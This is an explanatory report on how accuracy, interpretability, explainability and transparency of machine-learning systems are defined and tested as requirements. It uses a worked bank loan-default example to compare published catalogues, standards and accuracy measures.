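# How accuracy, interpretability, explainability and transparency of machine-learning systems are defined and how they differ

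## Machine-learning systems and requirements on their quality

Accuracy, interpretability, explainability and transparency are four qualities that people commonly demand of machine-learning systems, which are computer systems that rely on patterns found in data. Accuracy is agreement between a system's outputs and the correct answers. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the model, the learned part of the system, from its own structure. Explainability is the degree to which a given audience can understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. Transparency is the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the people it concerns. These are working definitions, because published definitions overlap and sources sometimes swap the terms. Contracts, standards and laws still use all four terms, so someone has to decide whether a particular system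 meets the requirements.

### Model and system

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rule that turns an input into an output, whereas a machine-learning system learns the rule from examples. Suppose a bank, the example used from here on, wants to know which loan applicants are likely to default (stop repaying). It gathers records of past loans, each showing what the bank knew when the customer applied, such as income, existing debts and years in the present job, and how the loan ended. A typical learning algorithm starts with a formula containing adjustable numbers and changes them step by step until the formula's outputs match the recorded outcomes about as closely as it can make them. This process is called training. The finished formula is the model, a function learned from data that turns an input into a prediction or other output.

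Prediction means applying the model to a new case. The model takes a new applicant's details and either flags the applicant as "likely to default" or does not. The applicant was not among the past customers, so the result is an informed guess. The model can flag someone who would repay or fail to flag someone who would default.

When a bank uses a machine-learning system, nobody at the bank writes the rule the system applies, so possibly nobody there knows it. Some models can be written out on a page, while others contain millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader individually. Much of the demand for interpretable, explainable and transparent systems comes from this difference.

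A machine-learning system consists of a model and the software, data, people and procedures needed to use it. At the bank, these include the application form, the program that checks and converts the entries, the screen on which a loan officer sees the flag, the officer's decision, the letter to the applicant and the routine for complaints. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a survey of 43 earlier studies, note that machine-learning code is a small part of a project and that most of the work goes into tasks such as managing data and configuration. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, define a component as the trained model and the pipeline that feeds it. This component sits inside a larger software system that also needs a part to monitor it. Their definition leaves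 out people, but the four terms in this report require including them, because understanding a decision takes a person.

Two banks could buy the same model and end up with different systems. At one bank, officers review every flag and often overrule it, while the other sends out refusals automatically overnight.

### What a requirement needs

A requirement states something a product must do or be. Engineers usually divide requirements into functional and non-functional ones. A functional requirement specifies what the system does, for example, "The system shall attach a flag or no flag to every complete application." A non-functional requirement specifies how well the system does it, for example, "The system shall do so within two seconds for at least 99 of every 100 applications." *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a recent review, makes the same distinction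 and treats quality requirements as a subset of non-functional requirements. Under the usual definitions, requirements for interpretability, explainability and transparency are non-functional, but it is debatable whether requirements for accuracy are.

The line between functional and non-functional requirements is not always clear. In *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), Glinz reviewed thirteen sources and found that two did not define the term "non-functional requirement" and the rest disagreed about what it covered. Part of the problem is that whether a requirement is functional can depend on its wording. Glinz gives three versions of a security requirement for customer data. The first, that the system shall prevent any unauthorised access to the data, is non-functional. So is the second, that the probability of a successful unauthorised access shall be smaller than 10⁻⁵. The third,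 that the database shall open the data only to users who have identified themselves by user name and password, is functional.

The wordings also differ in how they can be checked, which matters more to anyone judging the finished system. A tester can try out the password version and, at least in principle, measure the one-in-100,000 figure. According to Glinz, a purely qualitative wording cannot be verified directly. Instead, people can give their opinion of the running system or look for a derived measure that stands in for the quality they wanted.

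A requirement on a quality needs a measure, a threshold and a test. In the two-second rule, the measure is the time from when the officer submits an application to when the flag appears, and the threshold is two seconds in 99 cases out of 100. The rule as stated above does not yet include a test, which would specify which applications to time, on which machines, under what load, and who does the timing. Without a measure, the supplier may start timing after the slow part, and without a threshold, any time would meet the requirement. If no test is specified, the supplier can time just ten applications on an idle machine.

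In their standard 25030 on quality requirements, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2019) similarly ask for a measure and criteria for evaluating the result. They warn that stakeholders will otherwise interpret, build and evaluate a quality in different ways. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular measure, and it cannot supply the threshold, which has to come from how the system will be used. NASA's requirements checklist includes a practical question for setting the threshold: what is the worst that could happen if the tolerance were two or three times as wide?

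Almost everybody agrees to measure speed in units of time, or in volume per unit of time. Glinz points out that other qualities have no such general agreement, so the people concerned must first settle how to measure them. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on the software development life cycle, calls for explainability to have a measurable target with a threshold, just as accuracy and response time do. That is the right form for the requirement, but it presupposes agreement on how to measure explainability, which by Glinz's account does not generally exist.

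### Five things a quality can attach to

A quality requirement must also state which part of the system it applies to. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, distinguish five parts of a machine-learning system for which a quality can be defined. The bank examples are invented.

| Part | At the bank | A demand one could make of it |
|---|---|---|
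| Training data | The records of past loans | At most 1 record in 100 lacks an income figure |
| Algorithm | The procedure that fitted the model to the records | Two training runs on the same records give models that agree on 99% of applications |
| Model | The learned formula | It runs on the bank's own computers without changes |
| Results | The flags | The same application, entered twice, gets the same flag |
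| Whole system | Everything from the application form to the letter | A new loan officer can use it after an hour's instruction |

The three researchers met several times to decide which qualities apply to which parts of a machine-learning system, drawing on their own experience and on the titles and abstracts of sampled papers. They offer the result as a starting point. They concluded that explainability and transparency can apply to every part except the training data. That exception depends on their definition of transparency as a user's ability to infer why the system made a decision. Someone who defines transparency as disclosure might well start with the training data. The researchers did not assign accuracy or interpretability to any part, because their detailed analysis excluded most qualities for which a database search had returned more than 1,200 papers.

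Who can be held responsible for a quality depends on which part of the system it applies to. Lewis and colleagues sorted 80 groups of qualities, taken from standards and earlier lists, and judged that 44 could be tested on the machine-learning component alone and 10 only on the complete system. A bank that buys its model from a supplier can hardly hold the supplier responsible for any of those 10.

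Practitioners also disagree about whether non-functional requirements apply to the model, the data or the whole system. For *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as medicine, cars and computer security. Eight said that they define these requirements over the model, four over the whole system and two over the data; some gave more than one answer. Six said that they measure them over the model, four over the whole system and three over the data. The interviewees had little trouble measuring accuracy, since standard statistics exist for it, but they found explainability, among other qualities, hard to measure, and they often had no baseline to compare a result with. A chief data scientist in health care, comparing non-functional with functional requirements, said that "we are probably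 way behind".

The ten interviewees, six of them in Sweden and most found through contacts, cannot represent an industry, and several did not recognise the term "non-functional requirement" until the interviewers showed them examples. A follow-up survey, reported in *Non-functional requirements for machine learning* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2023), reversed the order found in the interviews, with 21 of 29 respondents defining such requirements over the whole system, five over the model and three over the data. The form of the question may explain some of the difference, because each respondent's answer counted once, whereas an interviewee could name several parts. About half of the respondents were also researchers. Like the interviewees, many respondents had difficulty defining these requirements, with 22 of 29 reporting problems in at least some of their projects.

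The gap between accuracy and the other terms remains. When Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners in 2025 which properties they test or ought to test, the practitioners mentioned accuracy and closely related properties far more often than any others. They placed interpretability and explainability among the five hardest qualities to test, and explainability also among the five least important.

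### The bank's draft requirement

The bank's model screens 10,000 applicants, of whom 800 would default. The example assumes that the outcome of every loan is known, including the loans the bank refuses, though no real bank has this knowledge. The model flags 940 applicants for refusal, 480 of whom would default. The other figures can be found by subtraction.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
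|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for refusal | 480 | 460 | 940 |
| Not flagged | 320 | 8,740 | 9,060 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

These numbers matter to several stakeholders, which is what requirements engineers call anyone who affects a system or is affected by it. The standard on requirements engineering by ISO/IEC/IEEE (2018) counts developers and customers among them. The applicant, who may be one of the 460 whom the model flags although they would have repaid, wants to know why and perhaps what to do differently next time. The loan officer has to decide whether to go along with a flag while other applicants wait. The developer needs to find out where the model goes wrong. An auditor later checks whether the system does what the bank has promised, and a regulator wants to know whether the bank is keeping to the law.

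With all of them in mind, the bank has drafted one line for its contract with the developer:

> The system shall be accurate, interpretable, explainable and transparent.

Engineers learn not to write sentences like this one, though few people at the bank would object to it. LSU's *Writing Requirements* (2022), a set of slides for space engineering students at Louisiana State University, has a checklist of terms that can't be verified, including "flexible", "user-friendly", "robust" and "adequate". The bank's four adjectives have the same problem.

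Even with full access, the auditor could not apply "accurate", seemingly the simplest word in the draft, because the draft does not specify which measure of accuracy counts, how high it must be, or whose applications to calculate it on. The model is right about 9,220 of the 10,000 applicants, or 92.2%, but it catches only 480 of the 800 who would default, or 60%. The developer will quote the first figure, and a worried regulator will quote the second.

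There is no number for "interpretable". The draft applies the word to the system, although in its narrower sense it describes the model, and doesn't specify who has to understand it. A formula that the developer reads easily may be opaque to the loan officer. "Explainable" raises a similar problem, since an explanation that helps the developer repair the model may be useless to a refused applicant, and the line includes no way to check whether the applicant has understood. "Transparent" requires some information to reach somebody, which could mean training records for the auditor or a sentence in the refusal letter stating that a computer was involved.

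The auditor cannot tell whether the bank has made four demands or fewer. The developer might hand over a single document describing the model and claim that it meets the last three demands. The applicant, who never sees that document, could complain that the system meets none of those three, and the contract gives the auditor no way to decide who is right.

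## Finding out what a text means by each word

The auditor could try looking up the bank's four adjectives. Researchers in requirements engineering have published catalogues that define each quality of a machine-learning system in one sentence. A contract can refer to one of these catalogues, but it has to say which one, because two published a year apart disagree about three of the four words.

### Two catalogues compared

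Habibullah and colleagues (2022) define 35 qualities, drawing on their own experience and a small sample of research papers, websites, blogs and forums. De Martino and Palomba (2023) reviewed 69 research articles for *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems* and identified 30 qualities. They compare their review with the earlier catalogue but word the definitions of accuracy, interpretability, explainability and transparency differently. The table shortens some of the definitions.

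| Word | Habibullah and colleagues | De Martino and Palomba |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The number of correct predictions out of all predictions | How closely the model's predictions "match the actual values" |
| Interpretability | "The extraction of relevant knowledge from a model" about relationships in the data or in what the model learned | How far predictions and the decision-making process "can be explained in terms of causality or human-understandable concepts" |
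| Explainability | How far the system's "internal mechanics" can "be explained in human terms" | How far the model's predictions "can be explained and understood by humans" |
| Transparency | How far a human user "can infer why the system made a particular decision" or visibly behaved as it did | How far the model's "inner workings and decision-making process" can "be understood and evaluated by humans" |

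The meanings of "explainability" and "transparency" can be reversed from one paper to another. Habibullah and colleagues use "explainability" for how a system works internally and "transparency" for the reasons behind a particular decision. De Martino and Palomba use "transparency" for the internal workings and "explainability" for the predictions.

Suppose two suppliers compete for the bank's contract. Openform hands over its model's formula with notes that a person can follow, but gives no reasons for individual flags. Reasonwell keeps its formula secret, but attaches a sentence to every flag giving the reasons for it. If the contract requires only explainability, Openform better meets the requirement under the 2022 catalogue, and Reasonwell does under the 2023 one. If it requires only transparency, the reverse is true.

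The exchange is not quite symmetrical. De Martino and Palomba include the decision-making process under transparency, which could cover the reasons for a single loan refusal, and they expect people to be able to evaluate the workings as well as understand them. They also refer to the model, whereas Habibullah and colleagues refer to the system. If a bank's officers often overrule the model's flags, nobody can infer why "the system" refused a loan without knowing what the officer did.

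The two definitions of interpretability have even less in common. De Martino and Palomba apply the word to both predictions and process, so it overlaps with their explainability and their transparency. It differs from them in requiring an explanation that is causal or uses concepts people understand. Habibullah and colleagues define interpretability as an activity rather than a degree. Read literally, their definition covers an analyst who discovers from the model that people with many years in one job rarely default, even if nobody at the bank can follow the formula.

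The catalogues nearly agree on accuracy. Habibullah and colleagues use a single measure, the share of correct predictions, which is the developer's 92.2%. De Martino and Palomba don't specify how to count, so the regulator's 60% would also fit their definition. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an ISO/IEC specification's definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". A real bank needs the second half of that phrase because it has only estimates for refused loans.

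A text may also discuss accuracy without using the word. Habibullah and colleagues point out that machine-learning papers often write "performance" when they mean accuracy or correctness. In both catalogues, however, performance means working within set limits of time or throughput. A supplier who promises "high performance" may be using the word in either sense.

The definitions in the 2023 catalogue are based on 69 articles, of which 53 dealt with accuracy, 8 with interpretability, 6 with explainability and 4 with transparency. Only one article is listed under all of the last three terms, so the reviewers had little evidence of how authors distinguish them. They put accuracy in its own class, reasoning that nothing else resembles it, and grouped the other three under usability.

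### Conventions in wider use

In the wider literature on explaining machine-learning models, authors also follow several conventions for "interpretability" and "explainability". A reader who knows these conventions can often recognise which one a text follows.

Some authors treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, as Tim Miller does in his 2019 review of what the social sciences know about explanation. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a proposal for a common way of describing explanation methods, finds this usage particularly in surveys and applied work. It can be reasonable if the aim is for a person to understand a decision, since it may not matter whether they do so by reading the model or by hearing an account of it. But it causes trouble in a contract like the bank's, because a reader will normally assume that two words in one list impose two duties.

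Other authors distinguish interpretable models from explainable machine learning, and Cynthia Rudin's 2019 case against opaque models in high-stakes decisions rests on this distinction. An interpretable model has a form that people can follow directly. Explainable machine learning adds a post hoc explanation to an opaque model by analysing it after training.

*Clarifying Model Transparency* (Raj, 2025) illustrates this convention with two standard tasks, one of which is recognising handwritten digits. Nobody can state the overall rule the network follows, but a tool can colour the pixels that counted towards reading a given image as a 7. Raj concludes that this explains the single prediction, while the model as a whole remains uninterpretable.

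This convention is easy to apply because an auditor can see whether the supplier delivered a readable formula or an opaque one with an explanation tool attached. But if "explainable" describes opaque models with explanations added, a strict reader could say that no model is both interpretable and explainable, and that the bank has demanded the impossible in its draft. Raj avoids this problem by holding that every interpretable model is explainable by nature.

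The convention, as Raj presents it, also combines a distinction about the timing of an explanation with one about its scope, though the two don't always coincide. It associates interpretability with understanding the whole model and explainability with understanding one prediction. But a short formula also lets a reader work out one applicant's result, and an after-the-fact analysis can approximate the whole model, as Raj concedes. A reader who finds "explainability" in such a text still has to check whether the author means timing or scope.

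Raj's other task was to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. For one review that the model classed as positive, the explanation tool displayed words such as "cheap" and "least", all of which had counted against that verdict. A prediction may therefore be called "explained" even when the reader learns almost nothing about why the model made it.

Authors who distinguish interpretability from explainability also disagree about which implies the other. Zhong describes one line of work in which interpretable models are explainable by default because their workings are visible, and another in which explainable models are automatically interpretable but some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. The disagreement is partly about what "explanation" means. If any plausible account of an output counts, opaque models can have explanations too. If an explanation has to be correct,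 and perhaps causal, it is much harder to obtain, and a readable formula may not provide one. The formula might show that the model penalises short employment without showing that short employment leads to default.

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a technical specification, acknowledges that the field's terminology is inconsistent. It uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for the whole area, whichever label a regulator has put on a requirement. It defines explainability as a property of an AI system that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. The specification includes both readable models and post hoc methods as ways to achieve this. A note to the definition adds that a method need not produce explanations, since it may also enable people to make their own interpretations.

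A supplier who has to comply with several laws, each with its own wording, will find the ISO/IEC definition of explainability practical. It also includes the audience and the reasons, which neither catalogue's definition does. However, the word no longer specifies how a system should be made understandable. A bank that wants a formula its own staff can read would not get one by demanding explainability in this sense, because an opaque model with good explanations could qualify.

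Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) treats interpretability as the broader term and divides it into transparency, which concerns how the model works and has several levels, and post hoc explanation, which concerns whatever else one can learn from the model. This matches how engineers use the phrase "transparent model" and gives them a word for the opposite of opacity. But it conflicts with officials' use of "transparency" to mean disclosure. If a bank kept a one-page formula in a safe, its model would be transparent in Lipton's sense even if no applicant had ever heard of it. If the bank instead used a model that nobody can read but published its data sources, test results and complaints procedure, it would be fairly transparent in the official sense.

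NIST assigns each word a question. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. This scheme is easy to remember and separates disclosure from understanding.

The fuller definitions in the same chapter don't quite fit the three questions. NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. That information ranges from design decisions and training data to who decided to put the system into use, so it covers much more than "what happened". Interpretability is the meaning of the output in light of the system's purpose. A loan officer who knows that a flag means "likely to default", and implies nothing about the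 applicant's honesty, understands that meaning but may not know why this applicant was flagged. Yet NIST suggests addressing risks to interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction, which is close to what many authors call explaining it.

NIST has also changed how it uses these terms. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) took transparency to mean that a system's output is enough to judge compliance, and interpretability to mean that people can use the output to make a meaningful decision. Explainability already concerned the model's operations. NIST is now revising the whole of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Removing these would not affect the definitions,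 but other passages may change too, so a contract that relies on the definitions should cite version 1.0.

The next table sorts four of these sources by the idea they express. De Martino and Palomba could also have "interpretability" in both columns.

| Source | Word for understanding how it works inside | Word for understanding why it gave a particular output |
|---|---|---|
| Habibullah and colleagues | Explainability | Transparency |
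| De Martino and Palomba | Transparency | Explainability |
| NIST | Explainability | Interpretability |
| Raj | Interpretability | Explainability |

All three words appear in both columns, so if a requirement uses one of them without defining it, a supplier can't reliably tell which kind of understanding the customer wants. This reference follows the usage in Raj's row and reserves "transparency" for disclosure, so that each idea has its own word, but other texts need not do the same.

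### How far people in the field disagree

A table of published definitions can exaggerate confusion, since people who work together may understand each other well. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people who build or study systems that process human language to define interpretability and explainability and to say how the two differ. Seven said that the words are interchangeable. Ten described explainability as explaining a model's output, "regardless of the model's inner workings and process", as one of them put it. Ten described interpretability as understanding the model itself, whatever the output.

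The majority usage is therefore the one in Raj's row. It is the reverse of NIST's, which attaches explainability to the mechanisms and interpretability to the output. The two groups also overlap. Seven and ten make 17, so at least two people who called the words interchangeable still gave explainability the output-centred meaning. They may use the words interchangeably in conversation but distinguish them on reflection, which is a reason to ask a supplier for a definition even when everybody at the meeting seems to agree.

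The interviewers sought people with experience of the subject, so beginners' mistakes probably didn't cause the disagreement. Dhaini and colleagues found that practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than researchers did, but they compared very few people. The paper gives the number of researchers as five in one place and six in another, and 94 invitations produced only 14 of the 15 interviewees. Most interviewees wanted common definitions. After reporting the distinction, the interviewers use "explainability" for both ideas in the rest of their paper.

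A statistic from the 2022 catalogue is weaker evidence than it looks. To estimate how much research exists on each quality, Habibullah and colleagues drew 50 papers from a database search for explainability and did the same for transparency. Each of the three researchers independently marked every paper as relevant or irrelevant after reading its title and abstract. Fleiss' kappa, which measures how well their marks agreed, was 0.22 for explainability and 0.70 for transparency.

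Kappa corrects agreement for luck. Three people who mark papers at random will still agree on some of them, and if they mark nearly everything "relevant" they will agree on most. The formula is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of rater pairs that agreed, counted over all papers, and Pₑ is the share expected if the raters had distributed the same marks at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On the scale the researchers used, 0.22 is "fair" and 0.70 is "substantial". The kappa for ethics was −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

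After discussing their disagreements, the researchers accepted 44 of the 50 papers (88%) for explainability and the same number for transparency. If 88% of their individual marks had also been "relevant", two marks drawn at random would agree with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or about 0.79, which is Pₑ. Putting the kappas of 0.22 for explainability and 0.70 for transparency into the formula then gives an actual agreement P of about 0.84 and 0.94. When one of three raters dissents on a paper, two of the three pairs disagree, so these figures correspond to split votes on about 12 of the 50 papers for explainability and about 5 for transparency, a difference of roughly seven papers.

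The figures measure how far the three researchers agreed on which papers were relevant. The researchers worked from one shared list of definitions and were not asked to define the words independently. They report that, for some qualities, they could easily separate papers on achieving the quality in a machine-learning system from papers that use machine learning to predict it in other software, but that this was harder for explainability and ethics. The low figure for explainability therefore shows that the topic was hard to delimit, even for three people using the same definition. The high figure for transparency doesn't show that the field agrees on what that word means, since De Martino and Palomba define it in nearly the opposite way.

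The exercise gave some reason to think that discussing definitions improves agreement. The researchers discussed their definitions and criteria for five qualities, then marked a second sample of 50 papers. Kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.72 for maintainability but fell slightly for usability, from 0.50 to 0.44. They did not repeat the exercise for explainability.

Definitions in this field also often rely on the field's other terms. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) collected the definitions in 100 articles reporting studies with real users and counted the keywords. In definitions of explainability, "interpretable" occurs three times among the goals. In definitions of explainable AI, the research field, "transparency" occurs eight times and "interpretable" five. If a contract defines "explainable" as "interpretable to the user",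 the auditor then has to look up "interpretable", which may itself be defined as "explainable".

### Four questions to ask of a definition

Since the same word can have several meanings, it is safer to examine each part of a definition than to rely on the word being defined. An auditor can do this for any of the four words by asking the four questions below. The questions overlap with the headings Zhang and colleagues used to sort their keywords (where, why, for whom, what and how), but those headings describe what definitions contain, and an auditor also needs to know what a definition lacks.

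**What is it a property of?** A term such as "interpretability" may describe the whole system or any part of it, including the training data. Zhong specifies which part in each term, with separate definitions for the interpretability of data, of a model and of an explanation, and for the explainability of a result. The last two are easy to confuse. If the bank can construct an account of why the model flagged an applicant, but writes it in language the applicant can't follow, the result is explainable but the explanation is uninterpretable. A contract that says "the system shall be explainable" covers at most one of two possible failures, an unexplainable result or an uninterpretable explanation.

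A definition may specify an audience, refer only to "humans", or mention nobody. The ISO/IEC wording, "a given human audience", requires whoever writes a requirement to specify the audience. "Humans" is worse because it doesn't make clear that an audience needs to be specified, so developers can count themselves as the audience. Experts interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues described explanations that made sense to them but were unclear to their clients.

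Accuracy is judged against actual outcomes, but the other three words often lack a standard. An applicant may fully understand an explanation that gives the wrong reason for a refusal, so a definition based only on understanding would accept an explanation that is clear but false. One of the interviewees wanted an explanation "so that it actually reflects what the model does", which makes the model's real workings the standard. Other possible standards are a specialist's knowledge of lending and the reader's success at a task, such as predicting the next flag. Each standard leads to a different test.

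**Must understanding occur, or only be possible?** Words ending in "-ability" suggest possibility, and most definitions fit this by using "can" or "enables". Zhong requires even less for explainability, only the capacity to give an account "intended to" make an outcome understandable, and acknowledges that giving an account does not guarantee that anyone understands it. The same question applies to disclosure. NIST's definition requires information to be available, so a page on the bank's website might satisfy it even if no applicant ever opened the page.

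The answer to this last question largely determines how much work the test takes. A few suitable readers who understand the reason might be enough to show that understanding is possible, but to show that applicants actually understand it, the bank has to ask them. If it refused all 940 flagged applicants and promised that nine in ten would understand the reason, 846 of them would have to understand it, and the bank would need to test a proper sample of those applicants.

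Many texts don't define these words. The best clue to what a word means is then usually the evidence the text requires. A clause that requires the supplier to deliver the formula and its coefficients concerns the model's internal workings, whatever its heading. A clause about giving a reason in each refusal letter concerns individual outputs, and a clause about telling applicants that a computer was involved concerns disclosure. If the text has no such clause, the word's meaning can't be determined, and the parties have to agree on one before anyone can test for it.

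Here are the four questions applied to three definitions from the catalogues.

| Question | Accuracy, De Martino and Palomba | Transparency, Habibullah and colleagues | Interpretability, Habibullah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property of what? | The model's predictions | A decision or visible behaviour of the system | Unclear, since the definition describes an activity |
| For whom? | No audience, and none needed | A human user | No answer |
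| Judged against what? | The actual values | No explicit answer, presumably the real reason | "Relevant" knowledge, with no test of relevance |
| Possible or actual? | Actual | Possible ("can infer") | Actual, since somebody has to extract the knowledge |

The definition of accuracy needs little clarification. Whether a prediction matches the outcome doesn't depend on who is looking, and accuracy measures only how often a model was right, not how often it could have been. The bank still has to choose how to count the matches and which applicants to include.

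The word "user" makes the definition of transparency ambiguous. The loan officer uses the bank's system, but the applicant is arguably only subject to it. On that reading, a refused applicant who has no idea why the bank said no could not complain of a lack of transparency. ISO/IEC list AI users and AI subjects as separate stakeholders, so a contract can easily include both. The word "infer" is also difficult to apply. Suppose the officer concludes from the screen that the applicant's debts led to the flag, when the model actually responded to the applicant's short time in their present job. Most people would say that the officer guessed wrongly and so failed to infer the reason. But the auditor needs a reliable record of the real reason to establish that, and with an opaque model there may be none.

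The definition of interpretability is the least suitable for a contract because it doesn't specify a reader or a threshold, and a single analysis can satisfy it. The supplier could have one analyst study the model and report that applicants with large debts and short employment default more often. That report would contain relevant knowledge about relationships the model has learned, and it might well help the bank's lending department, but the officers who work with the flags would understand the model no better than before.

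## Writing and testing an accuracy requirement

"Accurate" is the easiest of the bank's four adjectives to test. To replace it with a testable requirement, the bank has to choose a sense of the word, a measure and a threshold. If it chooses the wrong measure, it could reject a model that would save it millions.

### Four senses of the word

Accuracy in machine learning usually means the share of predictions that are correct, which depends on which cases are included in the denominator. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), the Indian edition of the international specification ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, counts only the cases that the model classified. If a model passes doubtful applicants to a loan officer without classifying them, those applicants are left out of the calculation, and accuracy may rise only because the model skipped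 the hard cases.

In a broader sense, accuracy means closeness to the true values. NIST uses the word this way, as do De Martino and Palomba. This sense suits predictions of amounts. A model whose house valuations are always off by 1% never gives a correct answer in the first sense, but most people would call it accurate.

ISO's standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) defines accuracy as requiring both trueness, which is how close the average of many results comes to the true value, and precision, which is how close the results come to each other. If the bank orders three valuations of a house worth 200,000, results of 179,000, 180,000 and 181,000 are precise but not true, while results of 170,000, 200,000 and 230,000 are true on average but not precise. The standard covers only results on a continuous scale, so it doesn't apply to the bank's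 flags. In machine learning, "precision" means the share of flags that are right, but a supplier with a background in measurement may promise "high precision" and mean only that repeated runs agree.

ISO's *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), also known as ISO/IEC 25059, calls the fourth sense "functional correctness", the degree to which a system "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision". A note adds that AI systems do not usually achieve this in all observed circumstances. A wrong result in ordinary software is a defect to fix, but the standard treats a certain error rate as normal in machine learning and therefore says that people need to measure correctness and incorrectness carefully.

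The standard uses this term in preference to "performance", which it treats as more general. For example, the Bureau of Indian Standards text discusses speed and energy consumption as well as accuracy under "classification performance".

All four senses of "accuracy" involve comparing an output with the world, unlike fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model. Statutes can also use "accuracy" to mean that personal records are correct.

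A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is in preparation. ISO's catalogue entry, *Quality models for AI systems*, still lists it as under development after a vote that closed in March 2026, and the software quality website arc42 has since listed a final draft on its page *ISO/IEC 25059*. CEN's European catalogue entry, *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), gives July 2027 as the publication date. The draft reproduced in that entry adds a quality model for AI services and a heading for environmental sustainability, and aligns the text with newer editions of related standards. It keeps the definition of functional correctness word for word, so a contract can cite the 2023 edition with little risk that this definition will soon be out of date.

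### Is accuracy a functional requirement?

De Martino and Palomba classify accuracy as a non-functional requirement, partly to follow the earlier papers they reviewed. They also argue that it fits the usual definition, because it gives a criterion for judging how well a system operates and does not prescribe a specific behaviour. ISO puts functional correctness under "functional suitability", together with the completeness and appropriateness of a system's functions, and keeps it there in its guidance on evaluating AI systems (ISO, 2024).

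The two positions are closer than their labels suggest, because ISO lists functional suitability in a quality model and so also treats correctness as a quality that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. De Martino and Palomba's first reason is only a report of what other authors have written. Their second depends on how one describes the function, which is Glinz's point about wording. If the function is to decide whether to flag each application, a coin toss would perform it, and accuracy is an additional requirement. But if the function is to flag the applicants who would default, a model that flags the wrong people doesn't perform it.

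The classification matters to the bank mainly if its contract treats functional and non-functional requirements differently. For example, the bank might be allowed to refuse delivery over a functional failure but only to claim a discount over a non-functional one. In that case the contract should specify which rule applies to accuracy.

### Measures from four counts

A confusion matrix, such as the bank's table of 10,000 applicants, compares a model's predictions with the actual outcomes. By convention, the class the model looks for is called "positive", which here means default. The 480 flagged applicants who would default are true positives (TP), and the 460 flagged applicants who would repay are false positives (FP). Among the unflagged, the 320 who would default are false negatives (FN) and the 8,740 who would repay are true negatives (TN). The next table compares the model with a policy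 of approving everyone.

| Measure | Formula | The bank's model | Approving everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 51.1% | Undefined, as there are no flags |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 60.0% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 95.0% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | (Recall + specificity) / 2 | 77.5% | 50% |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, which matters to someone looking at a flag. Someone worried about defaults needs recall, the share of defaulters the model catches. Specificity is recall for the good payers, the share of them the model does not flag. Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, however few defaulters there are.

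Approving every applicant is 92.0% accurate because 92% of them would repay. For this reason, the Bureau of Indian Standards text advises against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced. In one of its worked examples, with three classes, overall accuracy is 85.9%, but the classifier correctly identifies only 65 of the 223 cases in the smallest class. The average recall across the three classes, also called balanced accuracy, is 69.7%. The text also recommends comparing a model with a trivial rule such as "always predict the larger class", but never with that rule alone.

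### A gain of 0.2 points, or of 4.34 million

The bank's model is barely more accurate than approving everyone. It gets 20 more applicants right out of 10,000, which could easily be luck. Both policies approve the 9,060 unflagged applicants, so they differ only on the 940 flagged ones. The model is correct on 480 of these, and approving everyone is correct on the other 460. If the two policies were equally accurate in the long run, this split would behave like 940 tosses of a fair coin. The difference between heads and tails in 940 tosses has a standard deviation of √940, or about 31, so a lead of 20 or more in either direction comes up about half the time. The McNemar test, one of the methods in the Indian edition for comparing two models on the same cases, is based on this reasoning. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy runs from about −0.4 to +0.8 percentage points.

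Now suppose a default costs the bank 10,000, a wrongly refused loan costs it 1,000 in lost profit, and the bank refuses everyone the model flags.

Approving everyone: 800 × 10,000 = 8,000,000

Using the model: 320 × 10,000 + 460 × 1,000 = 3,660,000

The model saves 4.34 million because it removes 480 errors that cost 10,000 each and introduces 460 that cost 1,000 each. Sampling error affects this figure too, but the 95% interval, roughly 3.9 to 4.8 million, is well above zero. Accuracy does not reflect this saving because it counts all errors equally.

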